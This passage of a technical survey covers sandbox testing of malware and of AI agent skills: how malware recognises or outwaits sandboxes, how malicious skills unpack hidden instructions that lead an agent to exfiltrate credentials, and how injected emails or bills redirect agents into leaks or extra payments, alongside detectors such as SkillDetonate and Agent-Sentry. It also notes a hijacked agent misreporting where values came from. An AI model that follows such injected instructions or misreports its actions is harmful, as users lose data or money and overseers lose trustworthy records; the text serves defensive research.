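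### Visiting pages at Google's scale

Google applied the same method to its index of the web, which was far too large to visit page by page. *All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us* (Provos, Mavrommatis and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that used a classifier to score about a billion pages each day on features such as disguised scripts and oddly placed frames, which load content from another site. The system then opened only the most suspicious pages, about a million a day, in virtual machines running an unpatched browser, and found roughly 25,000 new malicious pages among them.

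The filter was set to flag about 0.1% of harmless pages and 60% of malicious ones. It did not send the other 40% or so of malicious pages to the virtual machines, but some of these could still get there because Google also tested random samples and pages that users reported.

Each visit lasted about two minutes. The system scored the page on the number of new processes, file changes and registry changes. It labelled a page malicious only if the score was high and at least one antivirus engine flagged something the page had sent. Over ten months, the system visited 66.5 million pages and labelled 3.42 million malicious. Another 3.39 million had high scores but sent nothing that an engine flagged, so Google labelled them only "suspicious". Requiring both kinds of evidence kept false positives negligible, but it left about half of the high-scoring pages unresolved.

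Many of the unresolved cases were probably real attacks. Provos and colleagues collected program files from pages that had started a new process, and the best of three antivirus engines recognised 70% of them on average. Two months later, they scanned the unrecognised files again with updated engines and counted any that still raised no alarm as harmless. By that measure, fewer than 10% of the original files were false positives. Some of these were popular software installers, which download more software once started, as malware does. The researchers had to list these installers as exceptions because their behaviour alone didn't distinguish them from malware.

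Avoiding disreputable sites offered limited protection. About 1.3% of Google searches returned at least one malicious page, and many of these pages belonged to ordinary sites that attackers had hijacked. Others carried malicious adverts. Sites with such adverts were only 2% of malicious sites but accounted for 12% of malicious search results, because advertisers favour popular sites. Half of the malicious adverts redirected visitors more than six times before delivering malware. The site's owner controlled none of these steps, and the advert could change between visits.

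### Programs that recognise the sandbox

Malware authors responded to sandboxes by writing programs that behave well inside them. Anubis, a free public sandbox built on the same emulator as TTAnalyze, was an obvious target and had analysed more than ten million samples by 2011. *Detecting Environment-Sensitive Malware* (Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti, 2011) lists the kinds of clues that programs used to recognise it. They included errors in the simulated processor, telltale file names, network restrictions and identifiers of a particular installation, such as a serial number.

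The sandbox's operators removed each clue only after it was discovered, so they were always behind. A sandbox that no program can recognise would solve the problem, but it may be impossible to build. Lindorfer and colleagues cite an argument that a program with internet access can always compare the machine's speed with an outside clock. Ether, a sandbox designed to be indistinguishable from a real machine, had no defence against this, and other researchers built a tool that detected Ether without using the internet.

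Lindorfer and colleagues instead looked for programs that behaved differently in different sandboxes. Their system, Disarm, ran each program several times in each of four sandboxes, which differed in Windows installation and in how they monitored programs. It compared network activity and lasting changes to the machine, and ignored differences that also appeared with harmless programs such as Notepad.

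The sandboxes ran at different speeds, so a program could do more in one than in another before time ran out. When one run recorded more actions than another, Disarm usually ignored the extra actions at the end of the longer run. It made an exception for programs that quit early or did very little, because programs often do this when they recognise a sandbox.

More than 400 of over 1,500 malware samples behaved differently in at least one sandbox. But about a quarter of the samples made different changes from one run to the next in the same sandbox, so Disarm needed repeated runs. Comparing only one run from each sandbox would have misclassified much of this ordinary variation as evasion. Some of the real differences between sandboxes were not caused by evasion either. For example, badly configured software in a sandbox sometimes stopped the malware from working.

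### Testing on real machines

Another remedy is bare-metal analysis, in which the suspect program runs on a physical computer, with no emulator or virtual machine for it to detect. The computer is difficult to clean afterwards, but Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel found a way to restore a running Windows machine to its earlier state within four seconds, without a restart. They tested 42 samples from seven malware families known to hide their malicious behaviour in simulated machines, and all 42 showed it on the physical one.

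The later *BareCloud* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2014) compared malware's behaviour on real hardware with its behaviour in other sandboxes. It identified 5,835 evasive samples among 110,005, or 5.3%. This is much lower than Disarm's figure, but the collections and methods were different, so it doesn't show that evasion had become less common. The 5.3% is also a minimum, since it includes only the evasion that BareCloud could detect.

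Programs are harder to observe on real hardware. An emulator can examine every instruction, but malware could detect monitoring software on a real machine. According to The Register (2014), BareCloud compared the disk after each run with its clean state. This reveals what a program left on the disk, but a program that steals data without saving anything would leave little there.

Lindorfer and colleagues report that closer monitoring, by recording individual instructions, could slow a program so much that its server timed out, and some malware then failed to communicate at all. Another technique, taint tracking, marks sensitive data and follows where it goes. In *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment*, Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar (2008) judge it quite robust for detecting attacks on benign software but "riddled with several difficulties" when the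 software itself is untrusted.

### Outwaiting and avoiding the test

A program can evade a sandbox without recognising it. It can do nothing harmful until the test is likely to be over, or fill the time with pointless calculations. HoneyMonkey and Google's system both stopped after about two minutes. Wang, Beck and colleagues chose that limit because shorter visits missed attacks and longer ones reduced the number of pages they could check. They expected attackers to try delays, but noted that a page that waits too long loses victims who close the browser. Delay is much less of a problem for malware that is already installed.

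A page can also attack only a random fraction of its visitors. If it attacks one in N, the chance of seeing an attack in k visits is 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵏ. At one in ten, a tester needs 29 visits for a 95% chance. Wang, Beck and colleagues accepted this weakness because the attacker also loses nine-tenths of the victims. That is a serious loss for an attacker trying to infect as many computers as possible, but it may not matter to one who can keep trying against a single valuable target.

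Cloaking is a more selective method, in which a site sends a clean page to visitors it believes are scanners. The simplest version checks the visitor's internet address. Wang, Beck and colleagues planned to counter it by using changing addresses from several large internet providers, so that attackers who blocked them would also lose many real victims. But a 2011 Google report, quoted in eWeek's *Google Analyzes Malware Activity for Attackers' Tactics*, found that cloaking was on the rise. Dark Reading's *Google Report* adds that attackers were adapting to all four common detection methods: virtual machines, simulated browsers, site reputation and antivirus engines.

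The same Google report found that social engineering was a growing problem for virtual-machine honeypots. Social-engineering pages persuade a person to download something, so a browser that never clicks won't trigger the attack. Such attacks accounted for less than 2% of the malware Google saw at the time, according to eWeek.

### Letting live malware use the network

Testers also have to decide how much internet access to give a suspect program. Malware that depends on a remote server may do nothing without a connection, but with unrestricted access it can send spam or attack other computers during the test.

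Provos and colleagues allowed only web traffic and DNS lookups. Much of the malware needed web access to show what it did, since a malicious page caused eight program downloads on average and up to 60. The system still recorded other connection attempts. More than half of the non-web attempts were to ports typical of chat servers, which criminals used to control infected machines.

Anubis redirected outgoing email to its own mail server so that spam programs could appear to work without sending any spam. Some versions of one spam program detected this by checking whether the server's greeting matched the real server's. Lindorfer and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between transparency and risk, because every restriction that protects outsiders is also a clue that the machine isn't real.

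### Running the code that stays hidden

A single run follows only one path through a program. Bayer and colleagues cite the Michelangelo virus, which activated only on the artist's birthday, so a sandbox would record nothing unusual on any other day. Bayer and colleagues proposed copying the running program whenever it reached a decision, then reversing the decision in one copy so that the sandbox could observe both outcomes. *Analyzing malicious code and infrastructure* (Moser, 2009) covers this approach, known as multi-path exploration.

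A careful version of multi-path exploration works out which input would make the program take the other path. For Michelangelo, it would find the date the virus was checking for, set the clock to match and continue. Forced execution is cruder. It makes the program take the other path without changing the date, so it can reach code even when nobody can work out the right input.

With both methods, the number of paths to explore grows quickly. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2²⁰ possible paths, or just over a million, so the tester has to choose which to explore. Forced execution can also put a program into a state that could never occur in normal use, where it may crash or do something no real user would experience. If the program needs a password to decrypt its harmful code, forcing it past the password check doesn't supply the password.

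### What carries over to agents

Skill scanners already face the problem that Moser and colleagues demonstrated with worms. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) disguised 1,613 real malicious skills and tested them on eight scanners. One method hides the harmful part until an agent uses the skill, much as self-extracting malware unpacks itself when it runs. More than 90% of the skills disguised this way got past every scanner. A lighter disguise cut the best static scanner's detection rate on MalSkillBench's malicious skills from 99% to 10%.

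A skill's scripts are ordinary programs, so they can use any of the evasions described above. An email can't time the processor or look for telltale files on its own, but it can contain instructions for an agent to do so. A website can still send a clean page to a scanner's address, whether the visitor is a browser or an agent.

The main difference is that a processor carries out a program's instructions exactly, while a model may follow an instruction, ignore it or refuse. A program also does the same thing again if its inputs and the state of the machine are the same, but a model's response can vary even when nothing else changes. Ji and colleagues define a malicious skill as one that does harm when an agent follows it faithfully. This definition treats skills as more like programs than they sometimes are, because agents don't always follow them faithfully in practice.

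If the agent does nothing suspicious during a run, that may therefore mean only that the model didn't follow the attack this time. An injection that works one time in ten is as hard to catch as a web page that attacks only one visitor in ten, though the injection's author doesn't have to spare any potential victims to make it hard to catch. The result also depends on which model is used, just as HoneyMonkey's results depended on the version of Windows.

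Forced execution has no exact equivalent for AI agents, because a model doesn't make a single yes-or-no decision to obey that a tester could reverse. A tester could tell the model to follow every instruction it reads. That would help show which instructions the content contains, but not whether a normal agent would follow them.

Prompt injection also resembles the attacks that browser honeypots were worst at catching, those that trick a user into downloading something. It usually works by persuading the reader to act. HoneyMonkey could treat any new program as evidence of an attack because its browser never agreed to install anything. An agent is supposed to act, so an action alone isn't evidence that it was attacked.

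## Running an agent on suspect content in an instrumented sandbox

A skill does nothing until an agent uses it, so a sandbox for skills has to contain a working agent. The tester also has to give the agent a task, something worth stealing and a way to send it out. If any of these is missing, a malicious skill may do nothing during the test.

### Choosing the agent and the task

The tester first installs the skill as a user would. Guo and colleagues ran their generated skills in a sandbox to check that the attacks worked. They put each skill in the folder where OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, looks for skills, then sent the agent a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. Running the bundled scripts directly would have missed attacks carried in the written instructions.

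The agent's model should be similar to the ones people use, because a more obedient model may show harm that few users would suffer.

The choice of task can matter just as much. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a PowerPoint skill with a compulsory "backup" step that sends the finished file to an outside server. The step is part of the procedure for editing an existing presentation, so a tester who asked the agent to create a new one could easily miss it.

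Zhao and colleagues deal with this by analysing the skill before they run it. Their static analyser traces where sensitive data might come from and where it might go, and they write a task that should lead the agent along that path. If the analysis suggests that a skill steals SSH keys, which programmers use to log in to other machines, the task might be ordinary work on a private code repository that needs such a key. The request has to sound ordinary because, if it told the agent to leak the key, a leak would not show that the skill was malicious. The analyser flagged 2,473 of 66,157 marketplace skills, and test runs and manual review confirmed that 627 were malicious.

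A tester who suspects nothing in particular has to try more things. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, activated skills through their documented entry points and with inputs that a language model wrote from each skill's description. They ran each skill three to five times with different inputs.

Pandey and colleagues ran most of their skills only once. They had found evidence that half of the skills could use a shell, but recorded shell use for only about one in twelve. An agent uses few of a skill's functions in a single session. Some skills included a setup script that changes the agent's permanent settings, but no instruction mentioned it, so the agent never ran it.

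### Decoys and network access

Testers plant decoys, such as fake passwords and keys, to tempt a malicious skill and to trace what it takes. Zhao and colleagues make each fake secret unique to one run, so if it later appears in an outgoing request, they know which skill took it and when. Stealing it does no harm because it doesn't unlock anything. They also supply a home directory and project files so the agent has something to work on. A test of the email about the contracts folder would use invented contracts as decoys, each containing a phrase that appears nowhere else.

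The tester then has to decide how far a harmful action may go. Ji and colleagues' sandbox lets the agent connect directly to the internet, so a skill can download the next part of an attack. Pandey and colleagues allowed no open access to outside networks. Their sandbox could still record an attempt to send data out, but anything that needed a reply from an outside server would have failed.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* describes a more cautious sandbox, which blocks harmful actions. Its agent tries the safe parts of a skill, such as setup checks and dry runs. When it reaches a step that would send out data or run an unknown program, it skips the step and records the instruction. This protects outsiders, but the tester can't see what the skipped step would have led to.

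The record of a skipped step also depends partly on the agent's account. An agent may claim it refused to send credentials that the skill never asked for. The designers therefore count such a claim as evidence only if they can trace the request to the skill's files. For these steps, the method is closer to reading the skill than to observing its behaviour.

### Recording the run and stopping it

The list of tool calls shows what the agent did but may not show the effects. If the agent runs a bundled script, the tool call might contain only the script's name. The script's actions appear in its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. Liu and colleagues recorded system calls, file changes and network traffic with standard Linux tools. Zhao and colleagues also recorded when the agent activated the skill,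 along with the arguments and results of each tool call.

Much of this activity comes from the agent itself. Pandey and colleagues ran a small group of their skills alongside a control, and the agent used a shell and read environment variables (settings that programs can look up) in every control run. Even the one-in-twelve figure for shell use may therefore reflect the agent more than the skills. For the full collection, they discarded any program or tool name that appeared in at least half of the runs. This removes common background activity, but it can't show whether the skill or the agent caused a less common event. Running the same task without the skill would be a better comparison, though it doubles the number of runs.

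Liu and colleagues set a time limit of 60 seconds, Guo and colleagues 360, and Ji and colleagues 900. Agents are slow because they wait for a model at every step, so an attack late in a long task could easily come after the 60-second limit.

When a run ends without visible harm, why it ended affects what the tester can conclude. Zhao and colleagues label a suspicion "refuted" only if the agent carried out the suspected step under full monitoring and the predicted harm didn't follow. If the agent refused, ran out of time or never reached the step, they label it "inconclusive". The stored trace needs to include the model, the task and the reason for stopping so that a later reader can tell these cases apart.

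A suspicious trace isn't proof of malice either. Liu and colleagues ran 4,287 skills, and 762 set off at least one alarm. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed that 157 were malicious.

### How SkillDetonate handles instructions that appear during the run

Ji and colleagues' sandbox, SkillDetonate, can track stolen data even when it passes through a language model or a program that encodes it. The sandbox runs OpenCode with a DeepSeek model in an isolated Linux environment and bases its verdict on operating-system activity rather than the agent's own assessment of the skill.

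Suppose a skill for publishing websites has instructions that look harmless. When the agent first uses it, a script unpacks a second set of instructions, which tell the agent to include the user's cloud credentials in a report. Another program compresses the report, and a third uploads it to a stranger's server. This invented example combines features of the attacks that Ji and colleagues tested.

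The second set of instructions doesn't exist yet when a scanner reads the skill. SkillDetonate therefore counts everything in the skill's folder as part of the skill, including files created during the run. When a new instruction file appears there, SkillDetonate gives the file's text to the agent in the same session, and the agent continues as if the file had come with the skill. Ji and colleagues call this "on-demand closure lift".

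This step makes the agent much more likely to reach the theft. It may also lead the agent to instructions that a user's agent would never have opened, so it is better for finding what a skill can do than for reproducing ordinary use.

### Replacing the secret with a marker

The agent now tries to open the credentials file. In SkillDetonate, such requests go through FUSE, a Linux facility that lets an ordinary program decide what happens when another program opens a file. SkillDetonate gives one of three responses:

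1. If the file belongs to the skill, it opens normally.
2. If the file is outside the skill and on a list of sensitive files, the agent receives a marker such as #data7 instead of the contents.
3. For anything else, the response is that no such file exists.

Each marker is new, so #data7 identifies one particular reading of one particular file. The real credentials never enter the sandbox.

The marker also makes it possible to trace data from a file into the model's output. Once a secret is in the model's context, ordinary monitoring by the operating system can record the model's next command, but not which parts of the context influenced it. SkillDetonate puts #data7 in the context in place of the secret, so if the model writes a report that contains #data7, that part of the report must have come from the credentials file.

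The claim by Ji and colleagues that the model can't launder data through its context holds only while the marker remains recognisable. If the model changed the marker as it wrote, a search for #data7 would miss it. Markers also don't look like real credentials, so a program that checks a key's format before using it might reject a marker, whereas a well-made decoy could pass.

### Following the data through other programs

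In the example, the agent saves the report and another program compresses it. The compressed file no longer contains the characters #data7, so a search for them would find nothing.

SkillDetonate relies on taint tracking. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for monitoring the operating system from within, to record which programs read files, write files and start other programs. From this record it builds a graph that connects programs to files. If a program reads a marked file, SkillDetonate also marks every file the program writes afterwards.

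The compression program reads the marked report, so the compressed file becomes marked. The upload program reads the compressed file and connects to the stranger's server, which completes the path from the credentials file to the outside. Encrypting or otherwise encoding the data between these steps would not break the path, because the graph follows reads and writes, not file contents. If a single program encodes and sends the data, SkillDetonate tracks the individual values inside that program.

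The rule for files is deliberately broad. If a program reads a secret and later writes an unrelated log, SkillDetonate marks the log too, which could cause a false alarm if another program uploads it. But the broad rule means SkillDetonate doesn't have to work out how a hostile program transformed the data, which is one difficulty of taint tracking on malware.

### Two rules for deciding what is harmful

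SkillDetonate reports a skill as malicious if the run breaks either of two rules. The confidentiality rule forbids marked data from reaching any outside address that isn't on an approved list. The stranger's server isn't on the list, so the upload breaks this rule.

The integrity rule covers changes to the machine. After the agent has read the skill, it may write on the skill's behalf only to approved folders, such as the skill's own. Installing, downloading or running a program from an untrusted source also breaks the rule. The rule would catch a skill that installs malware without stealing anything.

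Neither rule takes account of what the user asked for. Both rely on approved lists instead, so their results depend heavily on the quality of those lists. If a company's genuine archive is missing from the list, a skill that uploads marked files there will appear to be stealing them. The rules would also miss theft through an approved service.

### Results against a scanner and a language-model judge

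Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on SkillJect, a benchmark of skills with malicious instructions added, and on real malicious skills from MalSkillBench. They compared it with Cisco's scanner and with a plain LLM judge, which used the same agent and model as SkillDetonate but was only asked whether each skill was malicious. They also disguised copies of the skills as in their scanner tests, either by rewriting the suspicious text or by packing the harmful part to hide it.

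| Skills flagged as malicious | SkillDetonate | Cisco scanner | LLM judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **SkillJect, malicious** | | | |
| Original | 98.0% | 64.0% | 55.3% |
| Rewritten | 96.7% | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| Packed | 95.3% | 24.0% | 78.7% |
| **Real malicious skills** | | | |
| Original | 87.6% | 98.6% | 84.1% |
| Rewritten | 83.8% | 10.1% | 79.4% |
| Packed | 90.5% | 9.6% | 56.6% |
| **SkillJect, harmless** | | | |
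| Original | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten | 4.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Packed | 0.0% | 30.0% | 38.0% |

Disguising malicious skills barely affected SkillDetonate but made the scanner miss most of them. SkillDetonate's average recall was 96.7% over the three forms of SkillJect and 87.3% over the three forms of the real skills. It caught 89.3% of a fourth form of SkillJect, disguised with other researchers' method, lowering its SkillJect average to 94.8%.

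The scanner outperformed SkillDetonate by 11 percentage points on real, undisguised skills. Most of SkillDetonate's misses occurred because the agent read a malicious instruction but didn't follow it. The case for SkillDetonate therefore depends on how often attackers disguise their skills, and they have good reason to start once scanners become common. However, the disguises tested were meant to fool scanners, so the results don't show how SkillDetonate would do against an attacker trying to defeat its markers or graph.

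The 2% false-positive rate rests on little evidence. There were three false alarms in 150 tests, which covered only 50 different skills in three forms each. The harmless skills also seem to have been easy to recognize as harmless. Cisco's scanner flagged only 2% of them in their original form, far below its rates on the popular marketplace skills that Guo and colleagues used. Ji and colleagues give no false-positive rate for SkillDetonate on real marketplace skills, many of which install programs or contact outside services for legitimate reasons.

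### What each part contributes

Ji and colleagues also tested SkillDetonate with one part removed at a time. All of these tests used SkillJect.

| Version | Recall, all three forms | Recall, packed skills | False positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete | 96.7% | 95.3% | 2.0% |
| Without taint tracking | 95.8% | 96.0% | 16.0% |
| Without feedback of new instructions | 74.7% | 30.0% | 0.7% |

Taint tracking mainly reduced false alarms and made little difference to the number of attacks caught. Many harmless skills read a sensitive file or contact a server without sending the file's contents anywhere. Without tracking, SkillDetonate couldn't distinguish these skills from ones that steal data, and false alarms rose from three to 24 in 150 tests.

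Feeding new instructions back to the agent mattered almost entirely for packed skills. When Ji and colleagues turned this feedback off, the sandbox still recorded the unpacking, but the agent often didn't follow the unpacked instructions. Recall on the original skills stayed at 98%.

### Test skills chosen because they work in a sandbox

The 87.3% recall on real skills comes from 622 of the 703 malicious marketplace skills in MalSkillBench. Ji and colleagues kept only skills that ran on Linux, contained everything the attack needed and had an effect that would show up in system calls. They left out the other 81 because they couldn't reproduce the effect in a single Linux sandbox.

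This selection favours a dynamic detector. If r is the recall on the skills they kept and q is the unknown recall on the ones they left out, then recall on the full set is

R = (622/703) · r + (81/703) · q

For the original, undisguised skills, r is 87.6%. R would be 77.5% if SkillDetonate missed all 81 of the others and 89.0% if it caught them all.

Ji and colleagues argue that their result is a lower bound, because they excluded the 81 skills for engineering reasons. A better-equipped sandbox might trigger many of them. With their sandbox, though, R is probably below 87.6%, because a detector that relies on observed effects will usually miss a skill whose effect doesn't occur. A scanner could still read all 81, so excluding them also removes cases where reading a skill has an advantage over running it.

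Guo and colleagues selected the generated part of MalSkillBench in a similar way. They made 3,757 candidate skills and kept the 3,214 that passed a check in their own sandbox. About 95% of attacks carried in code passed, compared with 76% of attacks carried in instructions. The check gives good reason to trust the "malicious" label. But it also means that any other sandbox tested on these skills sees only attacks that have already left evidence in the first one. The check also removed a larger share of the instruction-based attacks, which are harder to trigger.

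Selection can also happen before anything runs. Liu and colleagues used static analysis to choose their 4,287 skills from a collection of 98,380, so their sandbox could not catch attacks in the other 94,093. Pandey and colleagues avoided this problem by running skills without filtering them first, but that approach spends most of the effort on harmless skills.

### SandyClaw, a commercial sandbox

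Permiso Security's *Introducing SandyClaw* describes a commercial sandbox for skills. The company launched it in April 2026, according to 中财网's *Okta近2亿美元收购AI安全公司Permiso* (2026). A customer uploads a skill, chooses a model and writes a test prompt. SandyClaw then runs the skill with a live agent and records the model's actions, file access, attempts to read credentials and network traffic.

SandyClaw decrypts outgoing web traffic inside the sandbox, so a tester can see what a skill tried to send as well as where. It checks the record with Permiso's own rules and four detection engines, including YARA, which looks for patterns in files, and Snort, which looks for them in network traffic. Permiso's description includes nothing like SkillDetonate's markers. If a skill encoded a stolen key before sending it, decrypting the connection would reveal only the encoded version, so a rule would have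 to recognise the encoded key or some other part of the theft.

Permiso Security claims that nothing a skill does goes unobserved. This could be true only of what the skill does during the run, and a single test prompt may exercise only one of its functions. The company publishes no detection or false-positive rates with this claim. It says customers get a full record of behaviour instead of a confidence score, which would at least let them check a verdict themselves.

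Permiso criticises scanners that rely on a language model, because a malicious skill can sway the model. But *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) reports that Permiso's own product, SandyClaw, also has a language-model component. The customer chooses the model, and the researchers used GPT-4.1 in their tests. A model that reads a record of a skill's behaviour has better evidence than one that reads only the skill, but the record can include text that the attacker wrote, which could also sway the model.

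### Applying the method to emails and web pages

All of these sandboxes test skills. A sandbox for email would also need decoys and simulated tools, in this case a decoy mailbox and documents, and tools for reading, sending and forwarding messages. To test the note about the contracts folder, the tester would ask the agent to summarise the day's email and check whether the agent tried to forward the decoy contracts. AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks, already provides much of this, although researchers use it to compare defences rather than to screen incoming messages.

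Some of SkillDetonate's methods would transfer easily to an email agent. A marker in each contract would show whether the contract's contents ended up in an outgoing message. The graph of programs and files would be less useful, because an email agent can do damage through one call to a mail service, and that call includes the recipient and the attachment.

Choosing the agent's task would be harder for an email than for a skill. A skill has a stated purpose, which suggests a request to test it with. An email could reach an agent that is summarising a mailbox, answering messages or searching for an invoice, and it may be harmful in only one of these cases. The tester could run the agent once for each common request, but would still have to decide which actions each request permits.

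For web pages, *WebSentinel* (2026) describes a detector that inspects the page directly, so the tester doesn't have to choose a task for an agent. It uses either code patterns or a language model to pick out the parts of the page an attacker could have contaminated, such as forms and user comments, then looks for injected prompts there. Running an agent on the page would show whether the agent follows a comment's instructions while comparing prices, for example, which WebSentinel can't show. But the tester would have to think of giving the agent that task.

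## Turning a recorded run into a verdict

A backup tool reads a user's files, compresses them and uploads them to a server. A data thief's program does the same, so a trace of those steps doesn't show which program produced it. Telling them apart depends on knowing what the user asked for and who controls the server.

Testers can check a recorded run against fixed rules about where data may go, or compare the agent with a hypothetical one that never obeys untrusted content. They can also have software, a language model or people review the run.

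### Rules about where data may go

SkillDetonate's ban on sending marked data to unapproved addresses is a typical data-flow rule. Such a rule always gives the same verdict for the same run, and a reviewer can check it by following the data's path. But errors in the list of approved addresses can make the verdict wrong.

An attacker can also learn a secret without receiving any marked data. Dongol models an agent that holds private notes and reads an attacker's email. A separate model answers a question about the notes and the email, and the agent sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. An injection can make the answer depend on the notes. Both digits are public constants, so the message passes the rule even though it reveals something private. A stricter rule could also track which decisions depended on private data, but it would probably mark much of what the agent did afterwards.

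### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

Dongol's relative security compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. An attack counts as a leak only if it reveals something the reference agent would never reveal. This comparison needs no list of approved recipients.

The formal definition compares pairs of runs. For a run r, Sec(r) is the user's private data, Act(r) is what the attacker sent and Obs(r) is what the attacker saw. Two runs leak the secrets σ₁ and σ₂ if

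Sec(r₁) = σ₁, Sec(r₂) = σ₂, Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

In other words, the attacker sent the same content both times and saw different results because the secrets differed. The agent is relatively secure if, for all its runs r₁ and r₂ and all secrets σ₁ and σ₂,

leak(r₁, r₂, σ₁, σ₂) ⟹ leak(v₁, v₂, σ₁, σ₂) for some runs v₁ and v₂ of the reference agent

The reference runs must start with the same memory and trusted inputs, but the attacker may send the reference agent a different message. The definition therefore allows the calendar disclosure described earlier, because an honest meeting request would also have produced it.

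A tester could apply this to the contracts email by running the agent on it twice, with different decoy contracts each time. If the stranger receives different files, the agent leaks. The tested agent then fails, because the reference agent, asked only for a summary, sends nothing in either run. A real model's behaviour varies between runs, so the tester would have to repeat them or look for the decoys in what was sent.

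The definition covers which secrets an attacker can tell apart, but not how much one message reveals. Suppose an agent is meant to tell anyone whether their guess at a secret is right, and an injection makes it send the whole secret. The agent still meets the definition, because for any two secrets, some guess would distinguish them. Dongol also defines a stricter version that this agent fails.

The main practical limit is that the plan must exist before the agent reads any untrusted content. Many agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last, so they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. Dongol's proofs, which the proof checker Isabelle verified, cover simplified models of agents rather than recorded runs.

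### An extra payment in AgentDojo

An attack can do damage without revealing anything. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a banking task from AgentDojo in which a user asks the agent to pay a bill. The bill contains an injected instruction to send a second payment, of a fixed sum, to the attacker. The agent makes both payments. The run passes relative security because the attacker learns nothing new from the transfer, even though the user has lost money.

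Dongol therefore adds relative integrity, which compares actions. It lists each run's trusted inputs and the tool calls that the agent's controls allowed, in order. If two runs have the same trusted inputs but different lists, the reference agent must be able to produce both, possibly after reading a different bill. The reference agent never pays more than once in this task, so the attacked agent fails.

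If the injection changes the payee instead of adding a payment, the agent passes, because an ordinary bill could have named the attacker as payee. The user may still have paid a criminal. Relative integrity measures only whether the injection achieved more than a false bill could, so it doesn't detect a weakness in the original plan.

EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft Copilot, gets the opposite verdicts. The agent leaked data through an image address, and it could already include images in its answers. Relative integrity holds because an honest email could have led to the same image request. Relative security fails because the address depended on the user's private data.

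Some attacks pass both tests. Dongol took recorded answers from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts that should grant access only to someone with the right code, and placed an invented private record behind each of 43 such prompts. A single input opened all 43 records. This passes both tests because the right code would have opened each record. When ordinary software checks the codes, however, no single input opens them all. A third property, relative robustness, rejects the attack because it requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions. Dongol selected these 43 prompts because the input worked on them, so they don't show how common the problem is.

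### Learning what ordinary runs look like

Most agents have no fixed plan, but their developers often have records of them working properly. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to decide whether a new action is normal. The paper contrasts its system with AgentArmor, which turns a run into graphs of how steps and data depended on each other, then checks the graphs against predefined security rules. It criticises AgentArmor for using a language model to help build the graphs, because an attacker's text could influence the model.

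Agent-Sentry records whether each value in a tool call came from the user's request, a trusted tool or an untrusted one. It then checks each proposed action in up to three steps.

1. A classifier calculates the probability that the action is malicious from 17 features, such as which tools the agent used before and whether a recipient's address came from untrusted content. It doesn't interpret the content's wording. Agent-Sentry allows actions below 0.33, blocks those at 0.66 or above and passes the rest to the next step.
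2. A lookup checks values such as recipients and account numbers against earlier harmless runs and their recorded sources. It can allow an action but can't block one.
3. An LLM judge compares any remaining action with the user's request. It also receives short excerpts from the untrusted content that supplied the values.

The agent reports where each value came from, and a hijacked agent could misreport this. One feature therefore checks whether a value the agent attributes to the user appears word for word in untrusted text.

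In the contracts example, the archive address is new and comes from a stranger's email. If the classifier's result is uncertain, the judge can use the fact that the user asked only for a summary. The genuine procedure is harder to assess because the judge is instructed to treat commands inside retrieved content as a sign of attack. It might block the office manager's real request, even though the user asked the agent to carry it out. Sequeira and colleagues also acknowledge that the judge can't reliably catch a fake invoice that differs from a real one only in the account number.

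Agent-Sentry was tested by replaying 5,380 recorded runs from seven simulated agents. It blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs, and only 3.1% of decisions reached the judge. Results were worse for the GitHub and shopping agents, which often need values from untrusted content for legitimate work. The 2,081 attack runs reuse injection tasks from two existing benchmarks, which have only 63 such tasks between them, so the runs cover many user requests but relatively few attacker goals.

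### Separating the agent's claims from the logs

The agent in the sandbox of *The Devil Wears Markdown* skips harmful steps, records them and gives its reason for skipping each one, so the verdicts have to account for steps it never took. Each test is a single run of up to 300 seconds, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent.

The sandbox separately records system calls, network traffic and changes to files. Only these logs can show that an action took place. If the agent reports that it refused an instruction, that can at most be evidence of malicious intent, and only if the instruction is in the skill's files. A security guide that mentions password theft isn't evidence of theft, and a program that failed because of a missing component shows only that the test was incomplete.

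### Calculating a score

Software then looks for suspicious patterns in this evidence and gives each one a base score of 40, 70 or 100, for low, medium or high severity. It multiplies the base score by a factor for the quality of the evidence, then applies any cap or minimum. A high-severity pattern scores as follows:

| Evidence | Multiplier | Limit | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Security-related remark with no source in the skill | 0.45 | At most 25 | 25 |
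| Weak supporting evidence, not observed in the run | 0.50 | At most 25 | 25 |
| Apparent intent with too little support | 0.55 | At most 30 | 30 |
| Intent traced to the skill | 0.70 | None | 70 |
| Dangerous instruction traced to the skill and blocked | 0.85 | At least 85 | 85 |
| Action observed in the run | 1.00 | None | 100 |
| Observed action confirmed by several independent records | 1.15 | Maximum score of 100 | 100 |

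The scores are then combined into one:

S = min(100, eₖ + 0.1 · Σᵢ≠ₖ eᵢ + B(C))

Here eₖ is the highest pattern score, and each of the other scores eᵢ counts for a tenth of its value. B(C) is a bonus of 0, 5, 10 or 15 that depends on C, the number of independent groups of evidence traced to the skill. There is no bonus if the sandbox has observed malicious behaviour directly. A total of 35 or more counts as malicious.

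Suppose a skill for formatting reports tells the agent to upload the user's project to an unknown server. The agent finds this high-severity instruction in the skill and skips it, for a score of 85. The skill also contains a medium-severity instruction to run an installer, which scores 70 × 0.70 = 49. Finally, the agent remarks that the skill might steal passwords, but nothing in the files supports this. That would score 100 × 0.45 = 45, which the cap reduces to 25. The total before any bonus is

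85 + 0.1 × (49 + 25) = 92.4

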